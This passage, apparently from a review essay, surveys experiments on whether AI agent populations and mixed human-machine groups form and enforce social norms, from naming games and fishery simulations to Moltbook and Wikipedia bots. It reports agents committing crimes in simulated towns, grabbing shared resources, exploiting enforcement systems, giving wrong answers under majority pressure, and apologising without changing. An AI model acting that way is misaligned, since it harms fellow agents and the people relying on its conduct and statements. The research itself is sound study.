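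The third condition is harder to defend for the rules that communities are most likely to need. If every lasting community forbids its members to kill one another at will, as Hart's argument suggests, that rule has only one possible outcome and so doesn't count as a norm. Anagnou and Salge could reply that communities differ about whom one may kill, and when. But their definition would then cover the local variations and leave out what the rules have in common. Social maintenance seems to be the more important condition for working out what keeps a community going.

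### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model into a naming game. Each turn, they paired two copies at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five turns. The experimenters instructed it to maximise its own points and didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

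When everyone chooses at random, two agents match one time in ten, so each loses an average of 35 points per turn. Once they all use the same name, each gains 100 points per turn, and an agent that switches alone loses 50. The shared name is therefore an equilibrium, but the agents still have to find it. With three of the four models, populations agreed on a name within about fifteen rounds. The fourth model, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

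The populations did not choose each name equally often, even when individual agents started out neutral. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time on their first turn. They almost always kept the name after a match and switched after a mismatch. But they treated the names differently once they had a longer history. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated until most populations ended up with M.

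Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a population would abandon the name it had agreed on, by adding agents that always used the other name. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any such agents.

Anagnou and Salge count the shared name as a norm, though only weakly because of the bias towards particular names. They infer that it is socially maintained from how the points work, rather than from an experiment that removed the points. That experiment would be worth doing, because the models might copy their partners even without points. The shared name is also a convention, so an agent that departs from it fails to match and automatically loses points. Nobody has to give anything up to punish that agent,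 so the game doesn't show that language models would enforce a rule against free riders.

Population size also mattered. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words. To study large populations, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended with "African" in the smallest population shown. This rose to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew.

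Each combination of model and words had a threshold population size, above which every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A few chance matches early on can make either word popular in a small group, but in a large group these chance effects average out and the agents' slight preferences decide the result.

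Above the threshold, the shared word fails the third test, so it is no longer a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition. In some cases, a large population that started out using the other word would have kept it, but the definition excludes outcomes that no population reaches from similar starting conditions. This is odd, because an agent that departs from the shared word loses as many points in the large population as in the small one. Still, it suggests that people who put thousands of copies of one model together shouldn't expect the variety of customs found across human villages.

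### Stakes learned from human text

The agents in the naming game pursued points because they were instructed to. Few agents outside the laboratory have a score. A company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training inclines it to help the supplier too. To predict what norms such agents would form, one has to know which goals already guide their behavior.

Experiments on conformity give some evidence. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose work Anagnou and Salge discuss, adapted this for language models. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then showed it a conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, and more often when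 the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

Nobody had told the models to agree with others. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models learned this tendency from text by people who did care what others thought of them, and call this an emulated stake. But the other participants were only lines of text that couldn't react to anything the models did, so the models were under no social pressure and no community was maintaining the behaviour.

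The models may also have simply treated the majority's answer as evidence, as a sensible person might. Bito and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by having models vote on questions with no correct answer in a simulated meeting. The models conformed more when other participants were said to have extra information. But five of the six models also conformed more when others might judge them, for instance when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. This is better evidence of a stake that others could use to influence a model, though it still doesn't show that real reactions from other agents would influence it.

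Training may provide some of the missing social pressure. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of a model's responses they prefer and the training makes similar responses more likely. Anagnou and Salge agree that this is a kind of social maintenance. But unlike someone who trains a dog with treats and can rely on its liking for food, the developer has to supply both the reward and the model's stake in getting it. When training ends, the rewards stop, but the model keeps acting as if pleasing people mattered. Anagnou and Salge don't count this behavior as a norm among models that people later put to work together, because those models never enforced it on one another.

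This verdict depends on who is included in the community. If the trainers, the users and the model all belong to one mixed community, its members enforced the pattern earlier, and it should count just as a rule people learned in childhood does. The company can also keep enforcing it by retraining the model when users complain. But that may take months, and the sanction may fall on a newer model rather than the one that misbehaved.

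### Learning an unfamiliar rule

A newcomer to a human community often has to work out its norms from how people react. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can do this. It uses 50 arbitrary norms invented for the test, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a familiar custom. Some forbid certain doors or areas, some set a direction or rhythm for walking, some require people to queue in a particular shape, such as a zigzag, and the rest specify who may use which seats and in what order.

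The model controls a newcomer in a simple simulated place, such as a café, where it has tasks like ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine other agents follow scripts. Any agent can break the norm, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step, visible to everyone. After 200 steps, the model writes down what it believes the norm is. It then has to use this belief in new episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its tasks without breaking the norm.

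| | Finished without a violation | Task goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempts | 88.0% | 100% |

The smaller models Li and colleagues tested almost never succeeded. The human figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it uses only the best performance among the roughly four people who attempted each of 25 norms. Comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol results shows that the model could usually follow an arbitrary rule once someone stated it, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

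The models improved their beliefs most after their own violations, less after seeing others sanctioned, and hardly at all after watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It watched other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but changed its mind only when it was sanctioned itself. People said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. A community would therefore have to sanction a model like this to teach it many rules that a child could learn by watching.

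The models did show some ability to tell a norm from a habit, the distinction Hart drew. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score remained perfect for six of the eight. After extra training, a small model that had never succeeded reached only 13.7% on norms it had not trained on, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

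Real norms are harder in one respect, because they usually have a purpose. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that a machine can't learn this purpose from examples of praise and blame alone. In their example, someone leaves out a plate of cookies for colleagues with a "Take One" sign. The colleagues take one each, and the person who invited them then takes back the plate with all the remaining cookies, technically without breaking the rule. A robot sanctioned for this might learn not to take back plates but still tip the remaining cookies into a bag. NormGym's rules have no purpose, so a model could do well there and still make this kind of mistake.

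### Apologies and actions

Language models are good at apologising. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may promise to change and then do the same thing again, so they want researchers to measure agents' behaviour rather than their statements about it. If a harsher sanction makes the apology longer but doesn't change the behaviour, it isn't affecting anything the model has at stake.

Even a real change in behaviour can be hard to interpret, because a sanction both penalises the offender and shows what the rule is. In NormGym, the newcomer gets a red X and also loses points. A model that stopped breaking the rule might be avoiding the penalty, or it might have complied from the start had it known the rule.

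An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose all the agents that book restaurant tables know the rule against spare bookings. After a breach, some agents get only a reminder, some pay a small fine, and some pay a large one. Every agent keeps a record of what happened, so that forgetting can't explain the result. If spare bookings fall as the fine rises, the agents act as if they care about something the fine affects. If a reminder works as well as a large fine, the agents are probably responding to the correction rather than the cost.

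The stake might still come from the instructions if a user has told the agent to save money. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing agents that have an explicit payoff with agents whose instructions leave them to decide what matters. They also propose replaying records of working systems after removing the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes, to see whether the pattern continues.

An agent that responded to reminders but not to fines could be an excellent neighbour if it was willing to follow the rules. But if Ben told it to overgraze no matter what anyone said, the other herders would have to fine Ben.

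## Experiments with populations of artificial agents

Software agents are easier to experiment on than people, who already have norms. A researcher can give a population of agents a rule, remove it, and run the same community a thousand times.

### Silly rules and false alarms

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses a simulation to study "silly rules", rules that make no direct difference to anyone's welfare. Its example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers. Boyd and Richerson's model explains how punishment can keep such a custom going, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know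 whether the custom could also benefit the group.

Each simulated group starts with 100 agents. Some are punishers, who punish anyone they see break a rule, and the rest never punish. In each round, the agents meet in pairs and a rule comes up at random. One agent in each pair is the possible victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider keeps the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers give up a small amount at every meeting to show that they are punishers.

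Before each round, an agent can leave for good and receive a payoff of 0 from then on. Ignoring the small cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Agents don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the partners they have met. An agent that starts as if it had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share at 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers its estimate only to 59%. An agent that starts with counts of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers also starts with an estimate of 60%, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%.

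A meeting under a silly rule reveals as much about a partner as a meeting under an important one, and the victim risks nothing. The model adds meetings under silly rules to those under important ones, so if nine rules in ten are silly, an agent has met about a hundred partners, instead of ten, by the time it has faced ten important rules. If the agent starts with the weaker belief and 60% of members are punishers, the chance that its estimate of their share is wrongly below half falls from 17% after ten meetings to about 2% after a hundred. If 40% are punishers, the chance that its estimate is correctly below half rises from 63% to 97%.

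The simulations, with 1,000 groups at each setting, followed this pattern. To simulate a false alarm, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the share of punishers at 60% but gave the agents the weaker belief. When signalling put little burden on the agents, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten rules were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. One time step is long enough for each agent to face one important rule. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often, and the survivors lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while groups with fewer silly rules took much longer to collapse.

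When agents already had good reason to be confident about enforcement, silly rules only did harm. With 60% punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.1 to an agent on average, because the agent is the victim half the time and its expected gain is then 0.2. If signalling reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per meeting, and there are ten meetings for every important one, the punisher loses 0.2 for every 0.1 it gains. Groups like this soon collapsed. If signalling reduces the payoff by only 0.0005, the punisher loses 0.005 for the same gain.

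So silly rules that are easy to follow help members judge whether their group is worth staying in, which isn't quite the same as helping the group last. The result also assumes that people who punish breaches of a dress code would punish theft too, which may often be false. If they ignore theft, a strict dress code will give people false confidence that thieves will be punished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars, join a human group. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules, but the simulation didn't test this.

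### Learning to enforce a taboo

The agents in that simulation never had to learn how to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of twelve agents that began with no skills and learned by trial and error. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and from then on every berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard for agents to work out which berry had poisoned them.

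In some populations, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that the other agents could see. Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Populations learned to avoid the poison only when they had a taboo. A third set of populations had a second taboo, against a harmless berry. These populations learned to enforce and obey the taboos faster, presumably because they had more practice at punishing. They also spent less time poisoned and ended up eating fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with two did. However, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing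 a pointless rule itself lowers reward.

Köster and colleagues supplied the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, which removes the problem of second-order free riders. The populations also couldn't die out or break up. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a community needs rules to last, but it does show how agents can learn from a rule something they can't discover alone, and how a silly rule can speed up that learning.

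### Sharing a lake

Language models can discuss rules as well as follow them. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents running the same model fish in one lake. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same numbers to a pasture and a river.

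GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Most of the fifteen models never did so in any run. Agents had no way to fine or expel one another, but being able to talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

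Later models often do better in games among equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared fund of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the fund doubled, up to the original $120. In some games one agent was a boss, who chose last after seeing what the others took. In others one agent was a king, who also chose last and could take everything that was left. Each entry in the table is the percentage of five runs that lasted all twelve rounds.

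| | Equals | One boss | One king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these kings acted against their own interests, so the result supports Hart's view that restraint depends on rough equality less than it seems to. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the fund. If all four took $15, the king earned 5 + 15 = 20 a round, or 240 over the game. If it instead took the remaining $75 in the first round, it earned 25 and then nothing. Hart's giants, by contrast, dominate others because they benefit from it. In the surviving runs that Borah describes, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round, when taking a lot did increase their earnings. So the experiment mainly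 shows how much damage a short-sighted agent can do once nobody can limit what it takes.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether a shared norm keeps a community going. Agents fished, had to eat, and could punish one another at a loss to themselves. The researchers didn't tell them how their actions affected their payoffs. In the full version, agents could also see how well others were doing and imitate them, and each round they proposed and voted on a norm for the whole group. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

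Communities with neither imitation nor a shared norm lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only imitation lasted 17.6, and those with only a shared norm lasted 27.1. This is good evidence that agreeing on a norm can help a community last longer, but the results differed greatly between models. With only a shared norm, GPT-4o communities lasted 16.7 rounds and the others 32.3. The content of the norm also mattered. Where fish bred quickly, some communities of smaller models that started with beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" caught too few fish and starved.

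In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needs seven fish a round from a shared lake. When the lake could easily feed everyone, communities that could make laws survived without starvation in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for those that could only talk, with 40 runs of each kind. The difference is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the six comparisons Rehm made. The software carries out the laws automatically, so a catch limit may be closer to a built-in constraint than to a norm.

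When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents, making laws raised the survival rate only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all the games they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim. Rehm then had agents vote on different forms of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55% when it applied only in a later crisis. The men of the *Mignonette* might also have found it easier to agree on drawing lots before they ran out of food. A common treasury of 100 units raised the survival rate to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared out the money and didn't need to expel anyone.

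More capable models don't necessarily avoid collapse. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), every team of agents eventually exhausted an orchard where apples grow back faster when more are left nearby. The study tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five. The agents couldn't communicate and had to discover how the apples' colour and ripeness affected their value and regrowth.

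In a second task, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, and one cooperative agent in a team of mixed models could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage. Such an agent couldn't save the orchard, because the others could eat any apples it left. The village's grazing limit addresses this kind of problem. But the agents had no way to agree on a limit and didn't fully know how apples grow, so it isn't clear which caused the collapse.

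### Reputation and punishment

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied cooperation between agents that never meet the same partner twice. Twelve agents running the same model start with 10 units each. In every round, one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. The giver sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents continue, and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This repeats for ten generations.

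Cooperation rose substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation started by giving 20%, and one from the tenth started by giving 6%. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations, cooperation rose for a while and then fell sharply. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, the first generation gave between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish this.

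When agents could see only one step back, Claude populations cooperated less and Gemini's gains disappeared. One explanation is that an agent who gave very little may be stingy or may have been refusing a stingy partner, and others can't tell which without knowing how that partner had behaved.

In another version, agents could punish a partner by spending units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters, and their populations became richer on average. Gemini agents did so in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. The power to sanction can therefore help or harm a community, depending on the agents in it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) also found that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, although better-designed systems can resist this.

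Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for metanorms, which are norms about punishment, such as a rule that people must punish cheats. Each of seven GPT-4 agents either took a test honestly, for about 50 points on average, or cheated, for about 30 more. The agents then learned who had cheated and discussed it. During the discussion, an agent could spend 20 points to take 90 away from another, so cheating raised an agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment was below one in three. The experimenters told each agent how bold and how vengeful to be.

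Agents punished most when they were both bold and vengeful. But in two of the ten runs with such agents, almost everyone cheated, and the group punished those who punished cheating. The other agents judged that punishing people for something everyone did disrupted order. In some runs, cheats also retaliated on behalf of other cheats. The metanorm in these runs protected cheating, although Horiguchi and colleagues say that their agents formed metanorms against failing to punish. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for bad customs of this kind.

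### Simulated towns, Moltbook and the AI Village

Some experiments give agents far more freedom. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes Emergence World, in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, each town had ten agents and laws against theft and destroying property. Euronews (2026) reports that the agents running on Claude committed no crimes and all survived the 15 days, while those running on Grok 4.1 committed 183 crimes and were all dead after four days. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes but did too little to stay alive, and all died within seven days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed more than 680 crimes, and the number was still rising when the experiment ended. One town per model can't show how each model usually behaves, but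 the GPT-5 Mini town shows that a community can die out even when its agents rarely break the law.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in thousands of forums, and earn a reputation score called karma. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many of them also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular forums, and enforced those norms even on outsiders.

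This is better evidence of social maintenance than the naming game provides, because agents reacted to one another without an experimenter awarding points for agreement. But it is uncertain how much of the behaviour is their own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human forums among about 185,000 active agents, but mentions continuing doubts about whether humans were also posting. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report that called Moltbook a network "any human can control". Agents built on the same model may also behave alike because of their training. Hiding karma and replies from agents in some forums would help to test this.

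*What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, a group of 27 agents small enough for one person to observe closely. The agents work eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops. They share a group chat, email and documents, but each can keep only a summary of its own past. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and condenses the file when it gets too long. This process can preserve a conclusion but lose the doubts about it, and other agents may then rely on that conclusion.

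Agents in the AI Village write guides for newcomers but don't show them to newcomers, and they have to relearn lessons they have already recorded. This is a serious problem for any community that relies on norms. A herding community can keep a grazing limit for centuries because older herders correct younger ones, and a written rule would do much less by itself. Still, the AI Village has lasted for over a year because the organisation AI Digest keeps running it. Moltbook also depends on people, who run the site and can switch off their agents. Neither case shows whether a self-supporting community of agents would last without norms.

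### Supplied goals and familiar games

Anagnou and Salge object that in most of these experiments, the researchers set both the agents' goals and the structure of their world. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, told their agents to maximise their units and let only the richer half continue. When agents then learn to reward generosity and shun free riders, they may only be doing what formal models of such games already predict. Language models are also trained on many texts about fisheries and prisoner's dilemmas, so they may be repeating how people in those texts behave.

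The objection that agents may only be repeating norms they have read doesn't apply to the two silly-rules studies, because their agents couldn't read. Researchers can also test language models on norms they have never seen. *Reading the Room* (2026), by Li and colleagues, uses 48 invented norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", which a model has to learn from how a community reacts. These tests can show that models learn unfamiliar norms, but not that such norms help a community last.

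Payoffs alone don't explain the results either. In the donor game, populations of Claude and GPT-4o faced the same payoffs and instructions but developed in opposite directions. Anagnou and Salge mention a public goods game in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less than some older kinds of model. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is also fairly robust, because nobody told the agents how their payoffs worked and the same models did better on average with a shared norm than without one. The vote may have led the agents to draw on texts about managing fisheries, but their communities still lasted longer. The source of their behavior matters more when predicting what agents will do in situations unlike those in the texts.

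The objection does count against using these experiments to show that machines need norms whatever their goals. The agents at the lake had to eat, or at least had a reason to want fish. Agents with no use for fish could leave the lake alone without any rule. But people will often give agents goals, as experimenters do. If several companies each tell an agent to catch as many fish as possible from the same lake, their agents will face much the same problem as the agents in GovSim.

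## Communities that already include people and machines

Whether norms can hold a mixed community together depends on its people as well as its machines. Norms that work among people may weaken once machines join if people feel free to cheat a machine or don't mind when someone else does.

### Earning trust by following norms

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people. In the game they played, a helper starts with money and a beneficiary starts with none. The helper either shares equally or keeps everything. A punisher sees this and can give up a quarter of her own money to make a selfish helper lose half of his. A trustor then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenters triple this amount,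 and the recipient chooses how much to give back. Trustors were always people, but bots could play the other roles. Participants didn't think that bots wanted money, but did think that bots behaved as if they wanted it.

The table compares groups where the beneficiary was a person with groups where it was a bot. The helpers and punishers were all people.

| | Person as beneficiary | Bot as beneficiary |
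|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a selfish helper | 48% | 27% |
| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share they sent to a helper who had not | 14% | 27% |
| Extra trust a punisher earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People who refused to share with a bot lost less trust than people who refused to share with a human, and punishing someone for refusing to share with a bot earned the punisher hardly any trust. People give something up to punish others, and a good reputation is one of the few things they get in return. Fewer people are therefore willing to enforce a norm that protects machines.

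Machines did better when they followed or enforced the norm. A bot that shared with a person earned 45 points of extra trust, compared with 54 for a human who shared. A bot that punished a selfish person earned 19 points, about the same as a human punisher. So people seem readier to accept a machine that enforces their norms than to defend a machine that someone has cheated.

Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure which norms others thought applied to machines. In their third study, trustors who believed that more people approved of sharing also gave more extra trust to helpers who shared. Participants generally underestimated how much people agreed. In the last two studies, the researchers told some trustors about this agreement. In one, the extra trust for bots that shared rose from 44 to 55 points, but the extra trust for people who shared with bots did not clearly rise.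 In the other, the extra trust for people who shared with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, but the extra trust for bots that shared did not. Telling people what others approve of probably helps, as Bicchieri's definition of a norm would suggest, but these studies don't establish when.

### How much the label matters

Researchers call people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". This penalty is hard to measure because machines often behave differently from people. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, avoided this problem by deceiving some of their nearly 2,000 participants into believing that their partners were machines. Everyone played a common-fund game in a group of four people, and those who believed that their three partners were machines gave between 2.4 and 4.0 fewer tokens per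 round.

The gap remained when players could only reward or only punish one another, but disappeared when they could do both. With rewards alone, people who thought they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after being rewarded, as if to see how little they could get away with. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this, though players used fewer than one in twenty of their opportunities to punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs another test.

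Players who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines gave as much as those who thought all their partners were human. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found something similar with 236 people, who played in groups of three people and one simple bot. Telling them that the fourth player was an AI changed their contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. People mainly responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. But they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the bot was free riding or single it out if it was.

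### Talking to a language model

People behave differently again when the machine can talk. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found people trusted and cooperated less when they knew their partner was a language model. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that a single conversation can be enough to prevent this decline.

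In one study, 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. If both players cooperated throughout, each therefore got an average of 30/(1 − 0.8), or 150. A player who defected against a partner who then never cooperated again got 37 in that round and an average of 68 afterwards, or 105 in total.

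Self-interest could therefore have sustained cooperation, but people who couldn't chat with the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The model almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little left to discuss after the first chat. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated slightly less than those who chatted with the model, though the gap had faded by the last few games.

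People also policed the model less. When players could chat every round, the most common strategy with another person, used by 40% of players, was to copy that person's last move. None did this with the model, and 40% cooperated with it every time. Always cooperating works well with a partner that behaves well, but it would leave people open to exploitation if a later version of the model did not.

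*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to be selfish, some to help their partner, and some to be fair while slightly favouring themselves. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as they did with other people. The helpful agents always kept their promises, and people cheated them more often.

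The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, but this doesn't show that machines should, because these agents also differed from the others in how they talked and reasoned. A better clue is that people who met fair agents expected most other participants to cooperate with those agents, whereas people who met helpful agents were split. When a machine is kind unconditionally, people may be unsure whether cheating it breaks any norm.

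### Machines as rivals and as go-betweens

A machine that follows norms better than people do may draw people away from one another. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, describes a game played in groups of ten people and five GPT-4o bots. One player chose which of two candidates to trust with 10 points. The experimenters tripled the points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Bots returned 19.1 points on average, and people returned 11.4.

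*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent pattern across three experiments with 975 people, in which players chose between human and bot candidates. When nobody knew which candidates were bots, players chose people about as often as bots. They came to expect more from people than people gave, attributing the bots' generosity to people. Labelling the bots made players avoid them at first but prefer them later. Competition from the unlabelled bots didn't make the human candidates more generous.

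Machines can also change a norm among people without being anyone's partner. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars in pairs over the internet. The cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and drivers earned more the sooner they arrived. At least one driver had to pull off the road and lose time, but the pair could share that loss by taking turns over ten rounds.

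Suppose Ada gets 10 for a clear run, 6 for pulling over and nothing if she crashes. If Ben drives straight on, she should pull over. Now suppose that when neither driver pulls over, both cars swerve automatically at the last moment and each driver gets 7. By driving straight on, Ada gets 7 if Ben does the same and 10 if he pulls over. She no longer has any selfish reason to pull over, and neither does he, so they both drive straight on and get 7. Taking turns would have given them an average of 8.

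Drivers who could send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you" took turns in 24.7% of rounds when they drove without assistance. With automatic braking, which stopped the cars but left the drivers to decide who should go first, this rose to 32.0%. With automatic steering, they never took turns. When the experimenters turned automatic steering off halfway through, drivers didn't noticeably start giving way again in the remaining five rounds.

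Losing this courtesy may have been worthwhile, since drivers with automatic steering crashed less and earned more than even the pairs who took turns without it. But when cars had both braking and steering assistance, drivers would have earned the most by taking turns, and they did so in only 5.3% of rounds. A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared physical cars with virtual ones in a sample of 120 pairs. Driving physical cars made people communicate and reciprocate more, but automatic steering outweighed this effect. In both experiments, the machine removed the situation in which people would have developed a norm, rather than leading anyone to break one.

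### Wikipedia's bots and their operators

Wikipedia has included machines since 2002, when a program called Rambot used census data to create about 30,000 articles on American towns. Its editors adapted their norms to cover bots. On the English-language site, anyone who wants to run a bot has to describe its task, show that other editors support it, and get permission from the volunteer Bot Approvals Group, which usually asks for a short trial first. The bot needs its own labelled account, and administrators can block it if it malfunctions. Its operator is responsible for everything it does and has to answer other editors' questions about it.

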